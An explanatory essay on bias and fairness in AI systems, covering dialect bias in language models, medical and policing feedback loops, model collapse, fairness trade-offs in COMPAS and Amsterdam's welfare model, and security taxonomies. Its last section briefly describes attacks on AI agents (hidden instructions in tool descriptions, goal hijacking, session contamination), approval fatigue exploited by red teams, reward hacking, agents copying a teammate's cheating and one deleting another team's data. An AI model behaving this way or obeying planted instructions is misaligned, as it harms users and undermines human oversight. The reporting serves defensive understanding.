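The gaps look different when a person's way of writing signals their race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on texts in African American English and standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers asked the models what the writer was like, without mentioning race.

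The language models that Hofmann and colleagues tested linked African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than any about African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans, even in the 1930s. The models matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, more often chose the death penalty for them. When asked directly about African Americans, the same models gave much more positive descriptions. The researchers also tested other dialects and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

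Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They measured the gap between the ratings of the two dialect versions by *Cohen's d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated one tweet at a time, d was between 0.59 and 0.69 for how articulate the tweet seemed, and below 0.2 for determination. When they rated both versions side by side, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's increased by 52% on average.

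Naming the dialect in the prompt made the gap larger for two of the three models in side-by-side comparisons, although Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest that it would make models behave better. All three models are small or old by current standards, and paid annotators wrote the standard versions of the tweets, some of which may be tidier than the originals. Rating a tweet is also very different from making a decision about a person. Still, when a recruiter ranks candidates against each other, the task is more like the side-by-side comparisons than the setting in which the bias looked moderate.

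Names produce small or reversed racial gaps in models' answers, while dialect produces large ones. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four signs of race on the same requests for advice about health, salaries and the law: the user's name, dialect, earlier conversation, or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". The study used 14.8 million prompts and three models. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signs gave opposite results about which race the model favoured, with margins of error that did not overlap. An audit that used a single sign would have disagreed with the majority about the favoured race in 32% of cases.

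The type of sign that indicated a user's race mattered more than which race it indicated. Across questions, the changes caused by the Black and White versions of the same sign had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for different signs of the same race. One reason is that a sign carries other information, since dialect changes the wording of the question and earlier conversations bring in other topics. Another is that the models often fail to infer race from the sign. GPT-5.2 inferred that a user was Black in 99% of cases when told so, but in only 10% when the user wrote in dialect.

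But a model can treat a group differently without identifying it. OLMo-2, one of the three models, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps. People who write in that dialect get different advice whether or not the model infers their race, so it hardly matters to them whether an auditor attributes the difference to race or wording.

### Medical advice

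Doctors in the United States give Black patients less treatment for pain than White patients, so a model trained on medical text might do the same. GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed racial differences on Q-Pain, a set of pain cases written by a clinician. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 more recent models on 50 of these cases and six new ones. It varied the patient's race and sex, sometimes stating them and sometimes implying them only through a name.

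None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the Q-Pain cases, the models' pain ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 were the same for all groups to within a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. The results for opioid decisions were less certain. In the first of the two experiments, which used four small models, the data could not rule out a difference of about 20 percentage points. Differences between models were far larger than any between patients. For the same White man, one model chose the high dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

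Omar and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in a much larger study, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They ran 1,000 emergency cases through nine models, with 32 social variations of each case. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for others. They also recommended more advanced scans for high-income patients. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and also found biases that changed with the task. One model, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

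The results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. The most extreme result in Omar and colleagues' study concerns sexuality and mental health, and Young and Matthews tested neither. They also used a single prompt with a fixed answer format, which may leave less room for bias than an open clinical assessment. Some other studies probably overstate bias because they count how often an answer changes when the patient's group changes, without checking how often it changes when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews cite a test in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when the same prompt ran twice. The evidence therefore supports the narrow conclusion that recent models rate the pain of Black and White patients about equally, but it doesn't justify trusting them with every group and every kind of medical decision.

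### How a model can pass direct questions

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapts a test from psychology, in which many people who sincerely reject prejudice still link "woman" with "home" faster than with "career". In the version for language models, which *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes, the model gets two names, such as John and Sara, and matches them to words such as "professional" and "kitchen". Most models that passed direct tests of prejudice still matched the words in stereotyped ways.

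The two results come from different stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns which words tend to occur together, so it can learn a stereotype simply because the stereotype is common in its training text. A later stage rewards answers that people or other models rate highly. A rater can see at once that an insulting generalisation about a group is bad, but unequal decisions are much harder to spot. The rejection of one applicant may look reasonable, and GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points appears only when someone compares thousands of matched pairs. The later training therefore corrects what a model says about groups far more than it corrects the model's decisions about individuals.

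Training on ratings can even make a model's bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites evidence that *reward models*, programs that stand in for human raters, tend to prefer standard English to African American English. Hofmann and colleagues found that training on human feedback widened the gap between what models said about African Americans and how they judged speakers of the dialect.

Explicit labels can also distort an audit in the other direction. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas about people from various groups. Most models favoured the labelled group less when a name replaced the label, so part of the favouritism was a response to the label itself. Letting a model reason before it answers may help, but *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the improvement is selective.

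### Predictive policing and the urn

In a feedback loop, a model's outputs shape the data for its next round of training. Predictive policing software, for example, uses past crime records to direct patrols, which then produce new records.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the process with an urn in which each red ball represents a crime record from district A and each black ball represents one from district B.

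1. Each morning, the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send their one officer to that district.
2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in district A or λ_B in district B.
3. If the officer finds one, the police add another ball of that district's colour.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The system never learns that the districts are alike, because a district that by chance has more records early on gets more visits, which produce more records.

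Now suppose that the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. The officer should spend 10/21 of the time in A, or 47.6%. The chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls. With equal numbers, new balls arrive in exactly the right proportion, 47.6%. But once A's share of the urn has fallen to 47.6%, only 45.2% of the new balls belong to A. The difference between the districts now counts twice, once in where the officer goes and again in what the officer finds. A's share keeps falling, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually reaches zero. A difference of one percentage point ends with all the police in one district.

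B's pile can take a very long time to dominate, however. Apart from chance, it grows like A's pile raised to the power 1.1. If the piles start equal, A's would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times its original size before B had 90% of the balls. With rates this close, the more realistic danger is that the split stays near where early luck or old records put it. The process runs faster if the system discards old data, as real systems do. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with figures for drug use in two areas of Oakland, removing each ball with a probability of 1% a day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the police, but within 1,000 days it was getting practically all of them.

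Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they are recorded no matter where the officer patrols. If reported crimes and crimes the officer discovers count equally, the formula for the Oakland areas gives the busier one 59.9% of patrols, only about three percentage points too many. This assumes that reports reflect the true crime rate in every area.

The full remedy corrects for how often the police visit each district, which they know. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system should ignore 90% of the crimes that officers discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in B. In the urn, the police draw a second ball after each discovery and add the new one only if the colours differ. The chance of adding a ball for A is then proportional to λ_A, whatever the urn contains, and the shares converge to the right values. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial system, this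 filter brought the predictions to around the correct ratio, though they remained noisy.

The filter corrects for where the police go but not for what they record there. In the example of North and South, where the police record half of the offences in North and a quarter in South, the filtered system would still send two thirds of the patrols to North. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if recorded crime doesn't match real crime, and considerable evidence suggests that it doesn't.

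### Models trained on the output of models

Language and image models create a similar loop when their output ends up on the web and developers collect it as training data. *Model collapse* is the decline in quality that can follow. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the basic cycle: a first model learns from real data and generates new data, and the next model trains only on that generated data.

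The simplest case is a bell curve. The first model draws n real values and fits a curve with the sample's mean and variance. The values lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is too small by an average factor of 1 − 1/n. The next model draws n values from the fitted curve, and the same thing happens again. After t generations, the expected variance is

σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t

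where σ² is the variance of the real data. With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 generations. This is an average over many such chains, and a few lucky ones pull it up. In a typical chain, only about 13% remains.

Rare cases disappear first. In the real data, about one value in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the centre. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, only about one in 1,000 lies beyond that same distance from the new centre. Rare kinds of text can disappear too. If a dialect makes up 0.007% of all documents, a sample of 10,000 documents has a 50% chance of containing none, and a model trained on that sample alone can't pass the dialect on. Real training sets are far larger, but some of the material in them is also much rarer. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites evidence that language models lose rare cases in this way, and that image and code models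 also get worse when they learn from their own output.

Besides sampling error, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two causes of model collapse: model misspecification and a training procedure that fails to find the best fit. Both kinds of error also build up from one generation of models to the next.

The main reply to these warnings is that developers can keep the old data. Suppose each generation adds n = 100 values to a growing pool, and the next model learns from the whole pool. The k-th fit then multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nk²), so the variance shrinks less each time because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool.

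| Generations | Variance left if new data replace old | Variance left if new data join old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

Keeping the data stops the decline almost completely, but researchers still dispute whether it prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarises work in which errors level off when data accumulate. It also describes a result that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulation only delays collapse.

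Some of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term when a model does significantly worse than one trained on the same *amount* of natural data. After 100 generations, the pool in the example contains 10,000 values, and its mean is typically off by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.01 for 10,000 real values and 0.10 for the original 100 alone. By that definition the pool has collapsed, although its variance is nearly intact. In practice, a developer would gain nothing from adding the synthetic values to the original 100, but would lose little accuracy.

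More recent work examines how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image-style generators that get some fresh real data in every round. When only 10% of the training data was real, the generated distribution kept spreading out, so collapse does not always mean that the distribution narrows. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. It also mentions a finding that biased data selection can speed up collapse, which matters because people tend to choose which outputs to publish.

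All these remedies require developers to have enough real data, and mixing in a fixed share of it requires them to know which data are real, which is increasingly difficult on the web. *SynthSentry* points out that the earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. An archive from before chatbots became common avoids the problem, but it contains nothing about later events, and groups that were scarce in the data at the time remain just as scarce in the archive.

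## Why corrections for unfairness conflict

A developer who finds a bias in a model first has to decide what equal treatment would look like. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures. The main ones compare groups in one of these ways:

- *Equal selection rates*: the model flags the same share of each group. This is also called demographic or statistical parity.
- *Equal error rates*: the false positive rate and the false negative rate are the same in each group. Another name is equalised odds.
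- *Equal precision*: flagged people turn out to be true positives equally often in each group.
- *Calibration within groups*: the model is calibrated for each group separately, so a score means the same risk in every group.

Calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision. Suppose a model flags everyone with a score above 50%, and the flagged men all score 55% while the flagged women all score 90%. If the scores are calibrated, the precision is 55% for men and 90% for women.

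### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It gives scores from 1 to 10, and its developer, Northpointe, labels scores of 5 and above as medium or high risk. In May 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. In the table, defendants with medium or high scores count as flagged.

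| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new offence on record) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about whether COMPAS was biased, though both had their numbers right. ProPublica concluded that it was biased because, among people with no new offence on record, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that such a score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the White defendants who received one went on to reoffend. Other researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated.

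When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be false positives. This stricter threshold addresses some critics' objection that ProPublica had set the bar for a flag too low.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings go together. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. The model correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who are truly negative gives the false positive rate:

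FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that a model has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups. In group A, with a base rate of 50%, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 47%. In group B, with a base rate of 30%, it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 20%. This difference arises whether or not the model's inputs include group membership.

The same formula accounts for most of the gap in Broward County. With the same precision and false negative rate as Black defendants, White defendants would have had a false positive rate of 27%, still 17 points below the 45% for Black defendants.

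When base rates differ, a developer can keep some of these quantities equal but not all of them:

| Kept equal | False positive rate, A and B | False negative rate, A and B | Precision, A and B | Selection rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, false negatives | 47%, 20% | 30%, 30% | 60%, 60% | 58%, 35% |
| Precision, false positives | 20%, 20% | 70%, 30% | 60%, 60% | 25%, 35% |
| Both error rates | 20%, 20% | 30%, 30% | 78%, 60% | 45%, 35% |

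In the middle row, the model misses 70% of the actual positives in group A. Chouldechova calculates that equalising COMPAS's false positive rates while keeping precision equal would make it miss about the same share of Black defendants who reoffend. In at least some cases, she prefers unequal precision, which a court could achieve by using different cut-offs for the two groups. The bottom row requires a model that predicts better for group A than the one in the top row. Without such a model, developers can equalise the error rates only by accepting more mistakes in group B.

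Which inequality matters most depends on what happens to the people flagged. If every flagged defendant spent 12 months in jail and nobody else did, people who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.4 months if they were Black and 2.8 if they were White. But some risk scores are used to direct help to the people most likely to reoffend. False negatives then do the most harm, and with the COMPAS figures, 48% of White defendants who needed help would miss out on it, compared with 28% of Black defendants who needed it.

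### The same conflict without a cut-off

A court could use the COMPAS score without turning it into a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't avoid the problem. They required calibration within groups and two kinds of *balance*: the average score should be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who don't.

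The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x that of people without it. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, so

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If a score is calibrated within each group and people who have the predicted outcome score 0.7 on average, people who don't have it must average 0.30 in a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.13 in a group with a base rate of 30%. Both averages can be the same in the two groups only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly, giving 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone else.

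Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Better prediction therefore makes the conflict milder. In the example with groups A and B, raising the precision to 0.9 and lowering the false negative rate to 0.1 reduces the gap in false positive rates from 27 points to 6. The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone computes the scores, so it applies to human judges as well as software.

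### When the labels are wrong

All these measures except equal selection rates compare the model with recorded outcomes, so label bias can distort them. COMPAS is supposed to predict new crimes, but the data record only those that the police connected to a suspect. Chouldechova points out that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the "false positives" may have reoffended without getting caught, and the share who did may differ by race.

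The objection is sound, but a limit on the number of wrong labels also limits the error in the result. Suppose that at most 10% of the people with no new offence on record had reoffended, and that all recorded offences were real. The true false positive rate would then be between 39% and 50% for Black defendants and between 15% and 26% for White defendants, so the direction of the gap would be certain. The two ranges overlap only if the share of undetected reoffenders could be above 21%, which is possible because so many crimes go unsolved.

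Investigators can sometimes measure an error directly. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, which can pair the wrong people. It checked a random sample of 400 cases and found mistakes in 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. A similar check for undetected crime is much harder, because court files don't contain unreported crimes.

### Correcting before, during or after training

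A developer who has chosen a fairness measure can choose among the usual corrections, which differ in when they intervene and in what information they require about people's groups.

| Stage | Typical method | Group needed for training? | Group needed for each decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (*pre-processing*) | Change or reweight the data | Yes | No |
| During training (*in-processing*) | Add a penalty for the gap between groups | Yes | Not necessarily |
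| After training (*post-processing*) | Use a different cut-off for each group | No, but needed to set the cut-offs | Usually |

A common reweighting method gives each example from group g with label y the weight P(g)P(y)/P(g, y). Suppose the training data has 500 people from each of two groups, with 300 positives in the first and 200 in the second. Each positive in the first group then counts 0.83 times and each negative 1.25 times, while in the second group each positive counts 1.25 times and each negative 0.83 times. After weighting, both groups are 50% positive, so group membership no longer predicts the label.

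Pre-processing works with any later model, and *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) notes that an organisation can use it to correct data before sharing them. But the developer adjusts only the data and doesn't control what the model learns from them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that these methods often provide no strong guarantee about how much they will reduce accuracy.

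In-processing minimises something like the usual loss plus λ times the gap between groups, so a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. Because it handles both goals at once, it tends to lose less accuracy than other corrections for the same reduction in the gap. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* found this even when comparing in-processing with its own method. But in-processing requires access to the training process, which a hospital or city that buys finished software seldom has.

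Post-processing avoids retraining, but when each group has its own cut-off, two people with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. The decision-maker also has to know each person's group. According to Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, fewer researchers have worked on methods that do not need this information at prediction time.

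### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried one of these corrections in its welfare system. Caseworkers check applications for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people's homes. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. From 2019 the city developed a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents an investigation of the project by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

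The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, but in the first tests the model was still almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

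Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results by nationality:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did nothing wrong | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was unfair to Dutch applicants by the last measure. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

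The city then reweighted the training data. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the difference between parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for one characteristic might leave other groups, such as migrant women, unprotected.

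The theorems show that the gaps can't all be zero when base rates differ, but a more accurate model could still shrink several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which less bias by one definition always means more by another.

In 2023 the city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias had reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. According to the journalists, it also sent more people to investigators than intended and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

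The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports more favourably that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. More published detail supports the journalists' criticism of the model's performance, but the platform may be right to call the bias analysis inconclusive. Suppose that half the applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The margin of error on that difference would be about 3 percentage points, so the women's rate could be 22% higher than the men's by chance.

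The alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain that the model did not discriminate. Some of the team had wanted another 12 months to improve it. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte. It returned screening to the caseworkers without correcting their own bias.

### Whether a correction lasts

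Smart Check looked fair on older applications but unfair on new ones. Lighthouse Reports could not establish why, but distribution shift is an obvious possible cause. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out which kinds of fairness survive a change in base rates. They assume a label shift within each group, so that positive cases become more or less common but look the same as before, and so do negative ones. The model's error rates then stay the same, so equal error rates remain equal. The selection rate is

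p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

and changes with p. Suppose a disease affects 30% of two groups, and a model has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30% in both. It flags 35% of each group with a precision of 60%. If the disease then rises to 50% in one group, the model flags 45% of that group and its precision there becomes 78%. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model can keep equal selection rates through such a change only if the shifts in the two groups happen to offset each other.

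Amsterdam's measure, the share of a whole group that a model wrongly flags, also depends on base rates. It equals (1 − p)FPR, where p is the group's base rate, so it can become unequal between groups when base rates change, even if error rates don't. Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating the new base rates from unlabelled data and resetting each group's cut-off, which worked in tests on artificial and partly artificial data. The method would not help if the signs of a problem application had also changed.

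A change in the sizes of the groups causes less trouble. If a model flags 80% of one group and 40% of another, the overall share it flags falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. If it flags both groups at the same rate, the overall share stays the same. Taturyan and colleagues define fairness as this stability, and their method aims to guarantee it for any mix of groups, assuming that the makeup of each group does not change.

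*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared corrections at all three stages on models trained with *synthetic data*, artificial records that imitate real ones. The program that generated the records added noise to protect people's privacy, which also changed the distribution. Post-processing remained reliable, while pre-processing and in-processing were more fragile, and tuning two of the in-processing methods did not change that ranking. But across 11,088 comparisons with pre-processing, post-processing came only 0.02 closer on average to the ideal combination of fairness and usefulness. Noise added for privacy also shifts data differently than a new year or a new city does.

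*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) tested a geographical shift by training models on Californians and using them to predict public health insurance coverage in eight states. Three established corrections gave nearly the same results as an uncorrected model in every state. Coverage rates in the original data were very similar across groups, so there may have been little to correct. The paper's method came closest to equal opportunity (equal false negative rates) in all eight states, but its predictions were worse in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where the data were least like those of the other five.

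## How security frameworks classify failures without an attacker

Amsterdam's Smart Check wrongly flagged more women than men, though nobody had attacked it or intended that result. Organisations often look for weaknesses in their software with a *security framework*, a shared list of the ways in which systems fail. Some frameworks cover only attacks, while others include accidents or assign them to a separate field, so the city might have looked for this failure with one framework but not with another.

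### NIST's list of attacks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out NIST's standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. They acknowledge that design flaws can also cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", but put such flaws out of scope.

Their scheme classifies an attack by the type of system, the stage at which it happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal can be to violate *availability* (people can use the system), *integrity* (it works as intended) or *privacy*. For generative systems such as chatbots, misuse is a fourth goal. The table applies the scheme to the spammer from the first section and to the X-ray model that relied on chest drains.

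| Question | Spammer who misspells "lottery" | X-ray model that relies on drains |
|---|---|---|
| What type of system is it? | Predictive | Predictive |
| When does the attack happen? | After deployment | No attack |
| What does the attacker want to violate? | Integrity | No attacker |
| What can the attacker control? | The wording of the messages | No attacker |
| What does the attacker know? | Only which messages get through | No attacker |

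The scheme lists the spammer's method as "black-box evasion", which means fooling a finished model without knowing how it works inside. The X-ray model also fails to work as intended, but its failure has no entry because the scheme defines an integrity violation as a "deliberate interference". Data leakage and badly chosen targets have no entry either, and wrong labels count as *data poisoning* only if somebody planted them. Even "misaligned outputs", which sounds accidental, is in a list of attacks.

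The narrow scope is reasonable for a document meant to give researchers and security staff a common language. The subject is already large, with more than 11,000 papers published between 2021 and July 2024. Vassilev and colleagues also leave conventional hacking to other lists, and write that the relation between resistance to attacks and other goals, such as safety, needs more work. NIST covers accuracy and fairness elsewhere.

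An organisation may treat a list of attacks as a complete list of failures. A hospital could work through every entry on the list, protect its X-ray archive from tampering, and still install a model that misses the patients who most need a diagnosis.

### Eleven attacks and six accidents

Siva Kumar and colleagues list 11 intentional failures (attacks) and 6 unintentional ones (accidents) in one document. For each attack, they note whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker has to know, and whether the attacker breaks the usual rules about access to a computer system.

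Only four of the 11 attacks, such as tampering with a model that other people will download, break those rules. In the other seven, the attacker uses the system much as any customer could. In one experiment, researchers copied a credit risk model in ten minutes by sending it 1,150 ordinary queries. Separating the two groups is useful to lawyers because laws against hacking often depend on unauthorised access.

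The accidents get much less detail. Each has a description and an example, and all six are listed as compromising the "Safety of the system".

| Accident | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The stated reward differs from the intended one | A program exploits a flaw in a game's scoring |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | A robot knocks over a vase while moving a box |
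| Distributional shifts | Conditions differ from those in training | A program that learned to avoid lava fails when the lava moves slightly |
| Natural adversarial examples | The model misreads an unaltered input | Researchers search ordinary inputs for ones that fool the model |
| Common corruption | The model can't handle everyday disturbances | Fog or noise in a photo causes errors |
| Incomplete testing | Nobody tested the system in realistic conditions | A developer prepares for doctored stop signs but not for one that the wind has knocked down |

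An engineer can use the first table to work out what to protect and from whom, but the second doesn't show who is harmed, how a team might notice, or whether the harm falls evenly across groups.

Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as one in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This describes reward hacking well, because the program does earn its reward, but it doesn't cover a model that misreads a foggy photo, because that answer isn't formally correct.

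The list omits biased data. The failure of the software that ranked patients by medical cost resembles reward hacking, but that entry covers only reinforcement learning, which the software didn't use. The list includes evaluation errors only as incomplete testing. That entry would cover the Epic sepsis model, but not a benchmark with wrong answers in its key or a model that had memorised the questions, because a test with either problem can be realistic and still mislead.

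The team developed the list with 23 outside partners, as well as standards organisations and governments. Software developers and lawyers often interpreted the machine learning failures they were shown as traditional attacks, such as data theft. This is a good reason to list accidents explicitly, because people trained to look for intruders may not think of them.

The list also gave Microsoft's engineers a threat model to apply to machine learning systems before release, and its security staff a standard way to classify vulnerabilities in them. A *bug bar* rates how serious each vulnerability is. These are all security tools, so they are better suited to problems like model theft than to bias.

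### Microsoft's lists for agents

In April 2025, Microsoft published a taxonomy of failures in AI agents, divided into security and safety. A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure harms users or society, and Microsoft gives the example of a system that serves some users worse than others without being instructed to. That fills the most obvious gap in the 2019 list. The taxonomy also separates failures that are new with agents from existing ones, such as bias and hallucination, which Microsoft says can become more likely or more harmful in agents.

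Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, adds seven categories:

- *Supply chain compromise*: an attacker hides instructions in a plug-in or a tool description that agents read.
- *Goal hijacking*: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent towards the attacker's goal.
- *Trust escalation between agents*: a compromised agent claims permissions it doesn't have.
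- *Visual attacks*: hidden text or images on a screen give the agent instructions that people don't notice.
- *Session contamination*: an attacker plants information early on that distorts the agent's later steps.
- *Plug-in abuse*: an attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools.
- *Capability disclosure*: an agent reveals its tools or safeguards, which helps an attacker plan.

All seven concern attackers, partly because of where the evidence came from. The first version relied mainly on interviews, threat modelling and early experience, while the update draws on a year of *red teaming*, in which specialists play the part of an attacker. Red teaming mostly finds ways to attack a system, so the update is good evidence that these attacks work, but it can't show that attacks have become a bigger problem than accidents.

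None of the new categories would cover the agent in Gray Swan's test that deleted 9,100 megabytes another team was using. Session contamination is close to what Vaid observed, except that Vaid's agents copied a teammate's cheating without an adversary.

Some of Microsoft's remedies would also work against accidents. The weakness its red team exploited most consistently was human approval. Agents ask a person to confirm risky steps, but people who get too many requests start to approve them without thinking, much as security staff stop investigating alarms that are nearly always false. Microsoft recommends splitting combined actions into separate steps before asking for approval, and basing the description of each request on the commands the agent is about to run instead of on the agent's own summary. A person who sees "delete 9,100 megabytes from a shared folder" can stop the deletion whether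 it comes from a mistake or an attack.

### The case for separate fields

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding intentional attacks. It classifies bias as a safety problem. A self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but easy to hack, and a medical system can be secure against data theft but biased.

A message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line illustrates the difference between accidental errors and attacks. To catch accidental errors, Alice adds a *checksum*, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message. Bob repeats the calculation and compares the results. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly garbled message goes undetected about once in four billion times. But an attacker who rewrites the message can calculate a matching checksum and go undetected every time. To prevent that,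 Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

The example shows why a good defence against accidents can be useless against an attacker, but it is less helpful for understanding biased data or a badly chosen objective. The checksum and the secret code both test whether the message arrived as Alice wrote it, so a false message from Alice would pass both. Similarly, police records can reach a model intact and still leave out most of the crime in one district.

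Lin and colleagues think a clear division between safety and security would help funders and lawmakers as well as researchers. Safety rules could then focus on testing before release, while security rules could focus on cybersecurity standards and incident response.

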